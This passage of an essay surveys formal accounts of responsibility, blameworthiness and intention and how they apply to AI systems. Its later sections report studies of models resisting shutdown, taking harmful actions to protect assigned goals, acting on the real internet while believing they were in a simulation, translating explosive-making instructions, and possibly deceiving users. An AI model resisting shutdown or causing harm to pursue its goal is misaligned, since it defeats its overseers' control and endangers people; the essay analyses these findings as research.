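Beckers uses an example about a bomb to show that the chance of causing an outcome is the wrong thing to minimise. Two switches, S₁ and S₂, control three detonators. The first detonator works if only S₁ is on, the second if only S₂ is on, and the third whenever S₁ is on:

B = D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ D₃, D₁ = S₁ ∧ ¬S₂, D₂ = S₂ ∧ ¬S₁, D₃ = S₁

One assassin controls each switch. The second assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the first will turn S₁ on. He turns on S₂, which guarantees an explosion. As it happens, the first assassin leaves S₁ off, and the bomb goes off through D₂. From the second assassin's point of view, there were four possibilities:

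| First switch | Probability | If he turns S₂ on | If he leaves S₂ off |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 0.6 | Explosion through D₃; he is not a cause | Explosion through D₁ and D₃; he is a cause |
| Off | 0.4 | Explosion through D₂; he is a cause | No explosion |

In the top-right entry, leaving S₂ off counts as a cause because it lets D₁ work, even though D₃ would have set off the bomb anyway. Beckers verifies this under NESS, HP and CNESS. Turning the switch on therefore raises the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1, but lowers the assassin's chance of causing one from 0.6 to 0.4. If responsibility required failing to minimise Q, he would not be responsible for an explosion that he made certain and would not have happened without him. Under the other two conditions he is responsible, because 1 > 0.6.

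This counterexample works only if the model includes the detonators. Braham and van Hees's games have only one equation, so the four equations here would reduce to B = S₁ ∨ S₂. In that model, turning S₂ on is always a cause of the explosion and leaving it off never is, so Q is 1 for turning it on and 0 for leaving it off, and the assassin is responsible. So Beckers's objection is strongest against someone who keeps Braham and van Hees's epistemic condition but adopts a more detailed account of causation, which they need anyway to handle late preemption.

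The firing squad is a problem for minimising P. Suppose that ten marksmen all have live bullets, that all the bullets strike at once and any one of them would kill, and that each marksman is certain the other nine will fire. The prisoner dies whatever a marksman does, so P(fire) = P(hold fire) = 1. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition, none of the ten is responsible for the execution, which Beckers calls "an unacceptable result". But a marksman is certain to be a cause of the death if he fires and certain not to be if he holds fire, so Q is 1 for firing and 0 for holding fire. All ten are therefore responsible under Braham and van Hees's condition and under Beckers's tie-breaker.

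| Case | Minimise Q (Braham and van Hees) | Minimise P (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner) | Beckers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second assassin, with detonators in the model | Not responsible (0.4 against 0.6) | Responsible (1 against 0.6) | Responsible, by the first clause |
| Marksman in the firing squad | Responsible (1 against 0) | Not responsible (1 against 1) | Responsible, by the tie-breaker |

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept the result that Beckers rejects. They discuss a man who votes for a candidate whom the army will install even if he loses the election. They think it reasonable that the voter has no blame for the result if the army is certain to succeed, but add that nobody could really be certain of this. A marksman could likewise allow for some chance that everyone else will miss. He would then be responsible under their condition, but with almost no blame, because their measure of blame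 depends on how much his shot raises the probability of death. If he never misses and each of the other nine independently has a one in ten chance of missing, that increase is one in a billion.

### Problems with the tie-breaker

An example from Braham and van Hees is awkward for Beckers and for their own definition. Joan would like to go to a wedding with two friends. She phones them and learns that one is going to a concert and that the other will come to the wedding only if all three go. Joan goes to the cinema with the second friend and misses a wonderful wedding party. Braham and van Hees think she is to blame for missing the wedding, but not for the three friends not being there together, since she could do nothing about the concert.

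This case has the same structure as the firing squad: the friends are not all at the wedding if any one of them stays away, just as the prisoner dies if any one marksman fires. Joan knew that P was 1 whatever she did. She was certain to be a cause of the three not being there together if she went to the cinema, and would not have been a cause if she had gone to the wedding alone. She is therefore responsible under the tie-breaker, and also under Braham and van Hees's formal definition, despite what they say about her. She does not meet Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition, but neither do the marksmen. No condition that uses only P and Q can separate Joan from a marksman, because both values are the same for each of them. The obvious difference is that shooting a prisoner may be wrong and going to the cinema is not. Beckers can reply that Joan is responsible for something that nobody would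 blame her for.

The tie-breaker also applies only when two probabilities are exactly equal. Suppose a marksman believes that the prisoner has a 0.999 chance of dying if he fires with the squad, and is certain to die if he holds fire, because an officer will then shoot the prisoner at close range. Firing minimises P, so neither of Beckers's clauses applies, and the marksman is not responsible for a death he is almost sure to cause. When a program estimates two probabilities from data, the estimates will rarely be exactly equal, so its verdict on such a case could depend on an error in the third decimal place. A programmer could fix this by treating probabilities within some margin of each other as equal, but someone would have to choose the margin.

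Q also depends on the definition of cause. Suppose one marksman is quicker than the others, so his bullet kills and theirs miss. If he held fire, he would still be a NESS cause of the death along a path, as in late preemption. Q would be 1 for both of his options, so he would not be responsible. CNESS avoids this result because holding fire is not a CNESS cause.

P is also easier to compute than Q. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that the time needed to compare actions by P grows only polynomially with the number of situations and actions. Finding Q requires a separate judgement about causation in every situation the agent considers possible, which can be much slower. Beckers's condition requires Q only when there is a tie.

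### Degrees of blameworthiness

A yes-or-no condition gives the same result for an agent who added 0.01 to the probability of a death and one who added 0.9. It also leaves out what the agent would have had to sacrifice to act differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob did nothing and Tom died. Bob's choice made the largest possible difference to the probability of Tom's death, but people don't usually blame someone for not giving up their life to save another person.

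Their *degree of blameworthiness* takes both into account. Let c(a) be the expected cost of an action, which may include effort, time, distress or danger, and let N be a number larger than the cost of any available action. The degree of blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is:

db(a, a′) = max(0, P(a) − P(a′)) × (N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))) / N

The first factor is how much more likely the outcome was under the agent's action a than under the alternative a′. The second is 1 if a′ was no more costly than a, and shrinks as a′ becomes more costly. The overall degree of blameworthiness of a is the highest db(a, a′) over all the alternatives.

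Suppose six people will die if an agent does nothing. If it pulls a lever, five of them will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. The agent does nothing. If pulling the lever has no drawbacks, the agent's degree of blameworthiness is 1 − 1 = 0 for the five deaths and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the sixth. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the case to show that an agent is blameworthy for an outcome only if another available action was less likely to lead to that particular outcome. Similarly, the agent's degree of blameworthiness is 0.8 for the fact that all six died but 0 for the fact that at least one person died.

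They give no costs for this case, so suppose that pulling the lever would injure the agent, at a cost of 40, that doing nothing costs 0, and that N is 100. The degree for the sixth death falls to 0.8 × 60/100 = 0.48, and the degree for the other five stays at 0. Now suppose the agent could also have shouted a warning, at no cost, which would have given the sixth person an even chance of survival. The degree relative to shouting is 0.5. This is higher than 0.48, so it becomes the overall degree, and the agent is most to blame for not shouting, even though shouting would have been less effective than pulling the lever.

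The degree of blameworthiness depends heavily on N. With the lever as the only alternative and the cost still 40, it is about 0.77 if N is 1,000 and about 0.02 if N is 41. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that N should depend on the situation and admit that the size of the reduction is "somewhat subjective". The costs are subjective too, because they come from the agent's own utility function. If N stays the same, an agent that strongly dislikes effort is less blameworthy than a more willing agent that makes the same choice. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) allows costs to come from society instead. An agent's own dislike of effort then no longer reduces its blameworthiness, but someone has to decide what society thinks an action costs.

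Braham and van Hees exclude alternatives that are too burdensome for the agent. They consider only "eligible" alternatives, which are those it would be reasonable to demand, and they leave it to a moral theory to say which ones qualify. Suppose a carjacker threatens to kill a driver unless he hands over his car, and says he will use it in a bank robbery. The driver hands it over, and bystanders get hurt. Refusing would have been less likely to contribute to the robbery, but it was not an eligible alternative, so the driver is not responsible. Beckers's definition considers neither burdens nor eligibility. On his approach, the driver may be responsible for the injuries, and the threat affects only whether he should be blamed.

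The degree of blameworthiness depends only on what the agent believed before it acted, and would be the same even if the outcome never happened. A machine can therefore compute it for each of its options in advance. The formula is meant for bad outcomes. If Bob could have shot Tom but didn't, his "blameworthiness" for Tom's being alive is 1, and it would be strange to praise him for not shooting. So for good outcomes, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare an action only with a default, such as doing nothing.

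### Beckers's degree of responsibility

Beckers turns his combined condition into a *degree of responsibility*. If an agent is not responsible, the degree is 0. Otherwise, take the actions with the lowest P, and among these let a* be one with the lowest Q. The degree is then:

d = P(a) − P(a*) + α × max(0, Q(a) − Q(a*))

The weight α sets how much the chance of causing the outcome matters compared with the chance of the outcome. For one member of the firing squad, the chance of the outcome, P, is 1 whether he fires or not, so the first part is 0. The chance that he causes it, Q, is 1 if he fires and 0 if he holds fire, so the second part, and therefore his degree of responsibility, is α.

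The same calculation can be done for the second assassin in the bomb case and for the pair of snipers who had different expectations of each other. If we ignore costs, the degree of blameworthiness is just the first part of Beckers's formula:

| Agent | Degree of blameworthiness, ignoring costs | Beckers's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Marksman certain that the others will fire | 0 | α |
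| Second assassin in the bomb case | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sniper who gives his partner a 0.9 chance of shooting | 0.1 | 0.1 + α |
| Sniper who gives his partner a 0.1 chance of shooting | 0.9 | 0.9 + α |

Beckers gives no value for α. It can't be 0, or the marksman would be responsible to degree 0. If it is above 0.4, the marksman, who made no difference to the probability of death, is more responsible than the assassin who made an explosion certain. That conflicts with Beckers's view that the probability of the outcome should come first. A small α reduces the conflict but can't remove it, because any fixed α is larger than some increases in P. A weighted sum therefore can't preserve the strict priority in the yes-or-no condition.

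The measure also has no fixed upper limit. Someone who acts alone and is certain to kill has a degree of 1 + α, so two researchers who choose different weights can't compare their figures directly. Dividing by 1 + α would put every result between 0 and 1. With α = 1, the lone killer would then get 1, the marksman 0.5 and the assassin 0.2.

### What the agent should have known

All these calculations use the agent's own probabilities, so they sometimes give an unacceptable answer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a driver who runs over a pedestrian after several beers, but who may have sincerely believed that an accident was unlikely. They also imagine a doctor who prescribes a drug that kills a patient with a heart condition, because he was too lazy to read the manufacturer's warning about this. Judged by their own beliefs, the driver has a low degree of blameworthiness and the doctor has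 none. Philosophers call such ignorance *culpable*, meaning that it is the agent's own fault and does not excuse what follows. *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, by the philosopher Peter Vallentyne, excuses only an agent who was *reasonably* unaware of what a choice would lead to.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by applying their formula, which works with any probability distribution, to the beliefs the agent should have had. For Friedenberg and Halpern, these could be the beliefs that society thinks a reasonable agent would hold. But the driver and the doctor went wrong in different ways. The driver already knew how much he had drunk, and a sober person with the same information would have judged the risk correctly. The doctor reasoned well enough from what he knew but should have known more, so one has to decide how much more he should have known.

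Chockler and Halpern's version of the doctor's case, in which the drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, shows the difficulty. Suppose the drug kills every patient with high blood pressure and harms nobody else, 30 percent of patients have the condition, and costs don't matter. Given his actual beliefs, the doctor's degree of blameworthiness for the death is 0. If he had read the warnings but not examined the patient, his degree of blameworthiness would be 0.3. If he had also measured the patient's blood pressure, it would be 1, because he would have known that the drug would kill. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a lawyer has to convince the court to use the beliefs the doctor would have had after taking both steps.

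A court could also use what the doctor believed after the death, when he would think it more likely that the drug was dangerous. According to Chockler and Halpern, different legal theories have used what the agent believed, what it should have believed, and what it believed afterwards. Halpern suggests in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that actual beliefs matter for intent, while the beliefs an agent should have had may be a better guide to liability. Greenberg notes in *What Does It Say About Me* that negligence can make someone liable in civil law, but criminal law often requires it to be "gross".

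Using better-informed beliefs can also excuse people who deserve blame. In *Formalizing the Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility* (2019), Beckers describes a man who hates a hospital patient and injects him with a medicine he knows the patient is allergic to. The patient dies of the reaction. The man did not know that the patient had a rare disease and would have died at once without the medicine. On his actual beliefs, he raised the probability of death from 0 to 1. A careful person would have read the patient's chart and known that death was certain either way, and on those beliefs the man's degree of blameworthiness is 0. Blaming both this man and the doctor would require using whichever set of beliefs gives the higher degree, and none of these definitions includes such a rule.

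Correcting an agent's beliefs also does not help when they are already right. Each marksman correctly expects the others to fire, and each of Friedenberg and Halpern's fishermen correctly expects the others to overfish.

One can avoid hypothetical beliefs by judging an earlier choice. When the doctor decided not to read the warnings, he probably thought there was some small chance that this would lead to a death, and reading them would have lowered it. The original formulas apply to that decision unchanged. But the resulting degree of blameworthiness would be very low, and it would be 0 if the doctor was confident that reading was pointless, so the most complacent agents would receive the least blame.

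None of the three conditions requires the agent to know that it is doing wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility requires such knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, some hold that the agent must be aware that the act is wrong, others that it need only believe the act has the features that make it wrong, and others that being capable of such awareness is enough.

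### Choosing a standard for a machine

A court can compare a doctor with other doctors, who have similar training and read the same literature. It is less clear what to compare a machine with. The driverless car that turned right hit a pedestrian whom a building had hidden from its sensors. Judged by what its sensors could detect, the car had no reason to expect a collision. A careful human driver couldn't have seen the pedestrian either, but would have known that people sometimes step out from behind buildings, and would have given a collision some probability. The car could also be compared with one that has better sensors or a better map, or with the same car given more time to compute. Each standard gives a different P, and so a different degree of blameworthiness for the same turn.

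Saying that a doctor should have read the warnings also assumes that he could have. A program can look something up only if its designers gave it that option, and many of its beliefs come from training data it did not choose. If a program has no way to discover a danger, saying that it should have known is a criticism of its developers.

An agent's probabilities may also come from a statistical model. *Learning Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility and Blame* (2018) builds Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition into probabilistic models learned from data. These models provide the probabilities that the formulas need, but those probabilities may differ from the ones a reasonable agent would have. If the data contain no cases of a rare side effect, the learned model may give it almost no probability, just as the doctor did.

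A machine that judges its own options has a further problem, because it can't use beliefs it doesn't have, including those it should have had. But it can treat gathering information as one of its possible actions. Suppose a medical system has read the warnings about the drug but has not measured the patient's blood pressure. If it prescribes immediately, the patient dies with probability 0.3. If it measures first and prescribes only when the drug is safe, the probability of death is 0. If measuring costs 5 more than prescribing immediately and N is 100, prescribing without measuring has a degree of blameworthiness of 0.3 × 95/100 = 0.285. The system can compute this before it acts and choose to measure.

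This works only for dangers that the system already suspects. If it has not read the warnings and considers no situation possible in which the drug kills, measuring seems pointless to it, and its degree of responsibility for prescribing is 0. In 2019, Beckers left "reasonable" models of the agent for future work, and his 2023 definition still uses the agent's own probabilities. If a developer trained a system to keep its degree of responsibility low under that definition, the system would have a reason not to look for dangers, because dangers it doesn't suspect don't raise the degree. To remove that incentive, someone other than the system would have to supply the probabilities used to judge it.

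## What the agent must intend

The bystander who diverts a runaway trolley away from five people knows that the trolley will kill the man on the side track. If we ignore costs, his degree of blameworthiness for that death is 1. In a variant known as the loop, the side track rejoins the main one ahead of the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. The bystander's degree of blameworthiness is still 1, but people typically find diverting the trolley less acceptable in this case. His plan in the loop depends on the trolley hitting the man, whereas in the original case he would be glad if the man jumped clear.

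Some moral rules depend on whether the agent intends an outcome, which can't be determined from the outcome's probability. The doctrine of double effect, for example, permits an action with bad effects only if the good effects outweigh them and the agent does not intend the bad ones, either as an end or as a means. A program needs a definition of intention to follow such a rule. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner base theirs on the utility function in the agent's epistemic state.

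### Intending an action and intending an outcome

Under one definition, an agent *intended an action* if it performed the action, had at least one alternative, and expected no alternative to be better for itself. A person having an epileptic seizure does not intend it, because they have no alternative. Whether someone who obeys a gunman intends to do so depends on whether the modeller counts refusing and dying as an alternative.

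The definition also handles a puzzle from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The thought agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death. But he took the pedestrian for a stranger and would have preferred not to hit him, so he intended neither the collision nor the death.

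Agents also perform actions intentionally without intending everything that follows. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. To make this exact, let U(a) be the expected utility of doing a. Let U(a′, **O**) be the expected utility of doing a′ if, in every situation the agent considers possible, the outcome variables in the set **O** took the values that a would have given them. An agent who does a *intends to affect* a variable if it belongs to some set **O** for which:

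1. U(a) ≤ U(a′, **O**) for at least one action a′ in a comparison set;
2. no smaller part of **O** meets condition 1.

In the original trolley case, suppose the bystander assigns each death a value of −1, so pulling the lever is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth −5. If the five were sure to live anyway, doing nothing would be worth 0, which is better than pulling the lever, so he intends to affect whether they live. If the man were sure to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth −6, which is still worse than pulling the lever, so he does not intend to affect whether the man dies.

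Intending to affect something is weaker than intending a particular result. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore say that an agent *intends to bring about* a particular value of a variable if it intends to affect the variable, thinks that value is possible, and thinks no other possible value would be better. They admit that "hopes" is often a better word when the outcome is unlikely, as when someone buys a lottery ticket.

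### Why the definition uses sets of outcomes

In another example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 units to Louis, and going to jail would cost him 200. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give no probability for jail, so suppose Louis puts it at 0.1. Planting the bomb is then worth 100 − 20 = 80. In a second version, Louis wants both of them dead, and each death is worth 50, so planting the bomb is again worth 80. The table gives the value to Louis of *not* planting it when one or both deaths would happen anyway:

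| Deaths that would happen anyway | Only Rufus's death has value (100) | Each death has value (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus's | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella's | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

In the first version, Louis would stay at home if Rufus were sure to die. He would also stay at home if both Rufus and Sibella were sure to die, but that set of outcomes is not minimal. Without the second condition, which requires a minimal set, Louis would count as intending to kill Sibella, though he is indifferent to her death.

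In the second version, neither death alone would keep Louis at home, because 50 is less than 80. If we tested one outcome at a time, we would conclude that Louis, who wanted to kill two people, intended to kill neither. The definition avoids this by testing the two deaths together and counting each member of the smallest sufficient set as intended.

### The comparison set

Daniel, a philanthropist, can fund a program that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, fund another that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, or do nothing. Each school or clinic supported is worth 1 unit to him, and either program costs 1 unit. The first program has a net value of 8, the second 6, and doing nothing 0. He chooses the first, and it seems clear that he intends to help both schools and clinics.

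The definition gives a different answer if the comparison set contains both alternatives. With 5 schools guaranteed, the second program would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, which is more than 8, but with 4 clinics guaranteed, it would be worth only 2 + 4 − 1 = 5. The schools alone are therefore a sufficient set, so Daniel intends to help only schools. If the comparison set contains only doing nothing, he would need both guarantees before giving up his program, so he intends to help both.

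Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner respond to the objection that this makes the choice of comparison set ad hoc by saying that people often compare what they do with doing nothing or with what others expect of them, and that a smaller set also takes less computation. But they don't always use the default action alone. In one of their examples, a man can save George, save both Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, or do nothing. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and any rescue subtracts 1, so he saves George, which gives him 9, rather than Tom and Jim, which would give him 8.5. If his choice is compared only with doing nothing, he intends only to save George. He also counts as intending to protect his shoes only if the comparison includes saving Tom and Jim, which they describe as the choice society would see as moral. A modeller may therefore need a view of what the man should have done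 before working out what he intended, which is awkward if the intention is supposed to help in judging him.

Including every alternative doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the man could also have robbed a bank, gaining 100 from the robbery but losing 200 by going to jail. If he were sure to stay out of jail, robbing the bank would be better for him than saving George. The definition therefore implies that he saved George with the intention of staying out of jail.

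It is better to treat an intention as relative to an alternative. Someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and would impress his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with a job that pays the same but would please his parents instead, he intends only to impress her. The first answer explains why he works, and the second explains why he took this job. But an agent that judges itself should not choose the comparison, since the man with the new shoes would prefer to be compared with someone who did nothing.

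### Means, side effects and certainty

In the loop case, whether the bystander intends the man's death under the definition depends on the model's variables. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, the bystander intends to hit him but not to kill him, because the collision, not the death, stops the trolley. If a single variable covers both, he intends the death too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate for someone who can't imagine the man surviving the collision.

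A similar problem arises with a student who studies to get good grades, which will get her a job. She values the grades and the job at 10 each, and studying costs her 1. Guaranteeing the grades also guarantees the job, so the grades are sufficient by themselves and, by the definition, she does not intend to get the job. To correct this, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring. The job and the accomplishment then form a minimal set.

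The definition has a further difficulty with agents who are certain that the outcome will happen whatever they do. In their version of Frankfurt's example, Jones poisons Smith, and Black would have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith if Jones had not poisoned him. They write that if Jones is certain of this, his degree of blameworthiness is 0 although he intends to kill Smith. But under their formal definition, Jones cannot intend the death. If Smith is sure to die anyway, guaranteeing his death changes nothing, so the death can never belong to a minimal set. The definition also rules out intent for a marksman who wants the prisoner dead and is certain that the rest of the squad will fire. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses another test, from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, under which an agent intends an effect if it would consider its action a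 failure without it. Under Duff's test, both men could intend the death.

The law also counts some side effects as intended. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) summarises seven requirements for a legal definition of intent from Hal Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021). One concerns *indirect intent*. For example, someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends to murder the passengers, even if he would be happy for them to survive. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test covers only direct intent, so under that test he did not intend the deaths. But he did kill the passengers knowingly, and a definition of responsibility can treat knowledge as a separate category.

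### Intention in the logic of "seeing to it that"

*A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) uses stit ("seeing to it that") logic and builds on three kinds of responsibility distinguished by the logician Jan Broersen. An agent is *causally* responsible for what it brings about, *informationally* responsible if it does so knowingly, and *motivationally* responsible if it does so knowingly and intentionally. Each kind can apply to a contribution or an omission.

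In the formulas, [α]φ means that agent α sees to it that φ, so its choice guarantees φ whatever the other agents do. K means that α knows something, I means that α intends something, and ◇ means that something was possible at that moment.

| Responsibility for φ | Contribution | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | [α]φ ∧ ◇[α]¬φ | φ ∧ ◇[α]¬φ |
| Informational | K[α]φ ∧ ◇K[α]¬φ | φ ∧ K¬[α]¬φ ∧ ◇K[α]¬φ |
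| Motivational | K[α]φ ∧ I[α]φ ∧ ◇K[α]¬φ | φ ∧ K¬[α]¬φ ∧ I¬[α]¬φ ∧ ◇K[α]¬φ |

If the plane bomber is certain that his bomb will kill the passengers, he is at least informationally responsible for their deaths. The last term in each formula requires that the agent could have guaranteed the opposite. If two snipers shoot together, neither could have guaranteed the victim's survival, so neither is responsible in any category. Ramírez Abarca acknowledges that this requirement is lenient on blameworthy agents. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) presents an earlier version of the logic without this requirement, in which both snipers are causally responsible. That version also lets an agent be motivationally responsible for something it does not know it is doing.

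The logic handles luck badly because a contribution has to guarantee its outcome. Someone who shoots at a victim with very little chance of hitting him, but happens to kill him, has not seen to it that the victim dies. At most, he is responsible by omission, for not preventing the death. Ashton also requires that an unlikely result can still be intended, so that long odds do not protect people who attempt crimes.

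The logic also has trouble distinguishing side effects from what an agent intends. Under its axioms, an agent intends everything it knows to be settled, and if it intends several things, it also intends whatever follows from them. The bystander knows that in his situation, seeing to it that the five live means seeing to it that the man dies. So if he intends to see to it that the five live, he also intends to see to it that the man dies, in both the original trolley case and the loop. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition distinguishes the two cases, at least with a suitable choice of variables.

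### Reading intention from behaviour

Stit logic takes intentions as given, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner derive them from a utility function. A language model has no written utility function. A system trained by reinforcement learning, where developers give numerical rewards for good results, has a written reward but may learn to pursue something else. Ward and colleagues therefore test whether a system changes its behaviour once an outcome is guaranteed. If it does, that outcome was part of its reason for acting.

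Ward and colleagues first revise Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which counts only the best possible outcome as intended. Consider an algorithm that recommends videos to maximise viewing time. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible outcome for the algorithm, though it can't influence whether this happens. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends the user to fall asleep, but does not intend the ordinary viewing that was its reason for choosing the video. Ward and colleagues instead guarantee outcomes only in particular contexts, and look for the smallest set of outcomes *and* contexts that would make another policy just as good. Under their definition, the algorithm intentionally causes viewing in the contexts where its choice makes a difference.

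A drawback of this solution, as Ward and colleagues prove, is that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome in a context where the outcome would have been the same under all its policies. If the sniper who gave his partner a 0.1 chance of shooting fires and his partner does too, the victim would have died anyway. Under their definition, this sniper did not intentionally cause the death, although he fired in order to kill. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gives the better answer here, that he intended the death. When judging responsibility, one can test only for intention at this step and use the causal condition to test what the agent caused.

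Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with their definition if the system maximises expected utility under every change to its environment and switches policy only for a strict gain. They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end. When researchers placed it in front of the agent, the agent carried on to the end, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in varied places stopped heading for the end when a coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

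They also tested GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user medical help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped trying when the user said "banana" but not when the user said "apple".

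One result was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may instead not have recognised the subject of the text until the user named it, like Louis with the pedestrian. Or the added sentence may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against avoiding harm. The sentence was supposed to change only one fact about the world, but it may also have changed the model's beliefs or goals.

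### Later tests

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a general form of this problem. Language models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, so a researcher who changes the description may not know whether the model's beliefs have changed or only the role it is playing. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on how well behaviour alone can, even in principle, predict what an agent with a model of the world will do in a new environment.

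A system may also fail a test for lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate ability from goal-directedness by measuring a model's abilities on subtasks and then checking how fully it uses them on the whole task. The distinction matters when testing whether a model will use harmful means. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) tested models in 94 conflicts between protecting a goal and avoiding harm. In some versions the prompt contained all the relevant facts, while in others the model had to open messages and work out which action would protect its goal. Models chose the harmful action less often when they had more to discover. A low rate of harm may therefore mean only that a model did not find the harmful option.

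What a model believed can be just as hard to establish. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access but were working on the open internet because of a misconfiguration. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports a follow-up test on one of these incidents. When the same model was shown pieces of evidence from the incident separately, it identified 79% as signs of a real system, whereas its reasoning during the incident had identified only 1% that way. If the model acted on a belief that nothing was real, it did not intend real harm, although the 79% suggests that it should have recognized that the system was real.

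People may disagree about what to call an action even when the reason for it is clear. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined why the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down in a test. The model's reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish its task, and the resistance vanished when the prompt stated that allowing shutdown took priority. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports resistance in several models, at rates that varied with the clarity and placement of the instruction. The Gemini result is evidence that self-preservation was not the model's final goal, but not that the resistance was unintended. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, a robot that avoids being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to avoid being switched off, as a means of fetching the coffee.

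Asking a model what it intended is not a reliable way to find out. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted a word into a model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. By default, the model said the word was an accident. When they also injected the matching concept into its earlier internal activations, it claimed to have said the word on purpose. The model's answer apparently depends on some record of what it was about to say, which researchers can falsify. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) instead reads an agent's plans and its beliefs about its surroundings directly from its activations, and compares them with what it does.

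Other proposals give a system a score. The *intention quotient* in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close an agent's policy comes to achieving or avoiding a given goal. It provides evidence of intention, but side effects can score highly too. Judged on that one choice, the bystander would score highly for the man's death, because none of his other options would make it more likely. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose rating systems from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, then averaging the ratings. They have not yet validated the method. A system rated 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else would average 3.2, their second-highest level of intentionality, even though it could not intend consequences it did not foresee. The score also describes the system as a whole, so it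 can't show whether the system intended a particular harm.

Some legal and ethical proposals look for intent in a system's design instead. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), a reward function built to get around copyright protection would be direct evidence of specific intent to infringe. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to the reasons for an algorithm's structure. The design may reveal what the developers intended, but the CoinRun agent shows that a trained system can pursue something else.

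Sceptics think researchers attribute intentions too freely. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises a study that treated a model's failure to mention a request as proof of spontaneous deception. A behavioural test would at least check whether the model would have acted differently if the user were sure to remain uninformed anyway.

### Whether responsibility requires intention

Beckers's schema has no condition on intention, so the bystander is equally responsible for the man's death in both trolley cases, and any difference between the cases is a matter of blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count intention, causation and blameworthiness as components of people's judgements of moral responsibility, but don't say how to combine them. Part of the disagreement is about words, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that other people might use "responsible" for what they call "blameworthy", and that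 the psychologist Bernard Weiner's concept of blame roughly corresponds to their blameworthiness together with intention.

There is also a substantive disagreement about how intention affects responsibility. Ashton cites the philosopher Alex Kaiserman's view that different degrees of intent should change how responsible an agent is, as well as how culpable. Ramírez Abarca treats responsibility as involvement that warrants praise or blame, so intention can increase it, but an agent can be causally responsible without any intention.

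If responsibility required intention, the drunk driver and the doctor who did not read the warnings would not be responsible, since neither intended anyone's death. Intention is also not enough for responsibility. If Louis's bomb fails to explode, he intended two deaths but is responsible for none, because nobody died. For praise, however, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do require intention. They set an agent's praiseworthiness for an outcome to 0 if the agent did not intend that outcome, but they allow blame for unintended harm.

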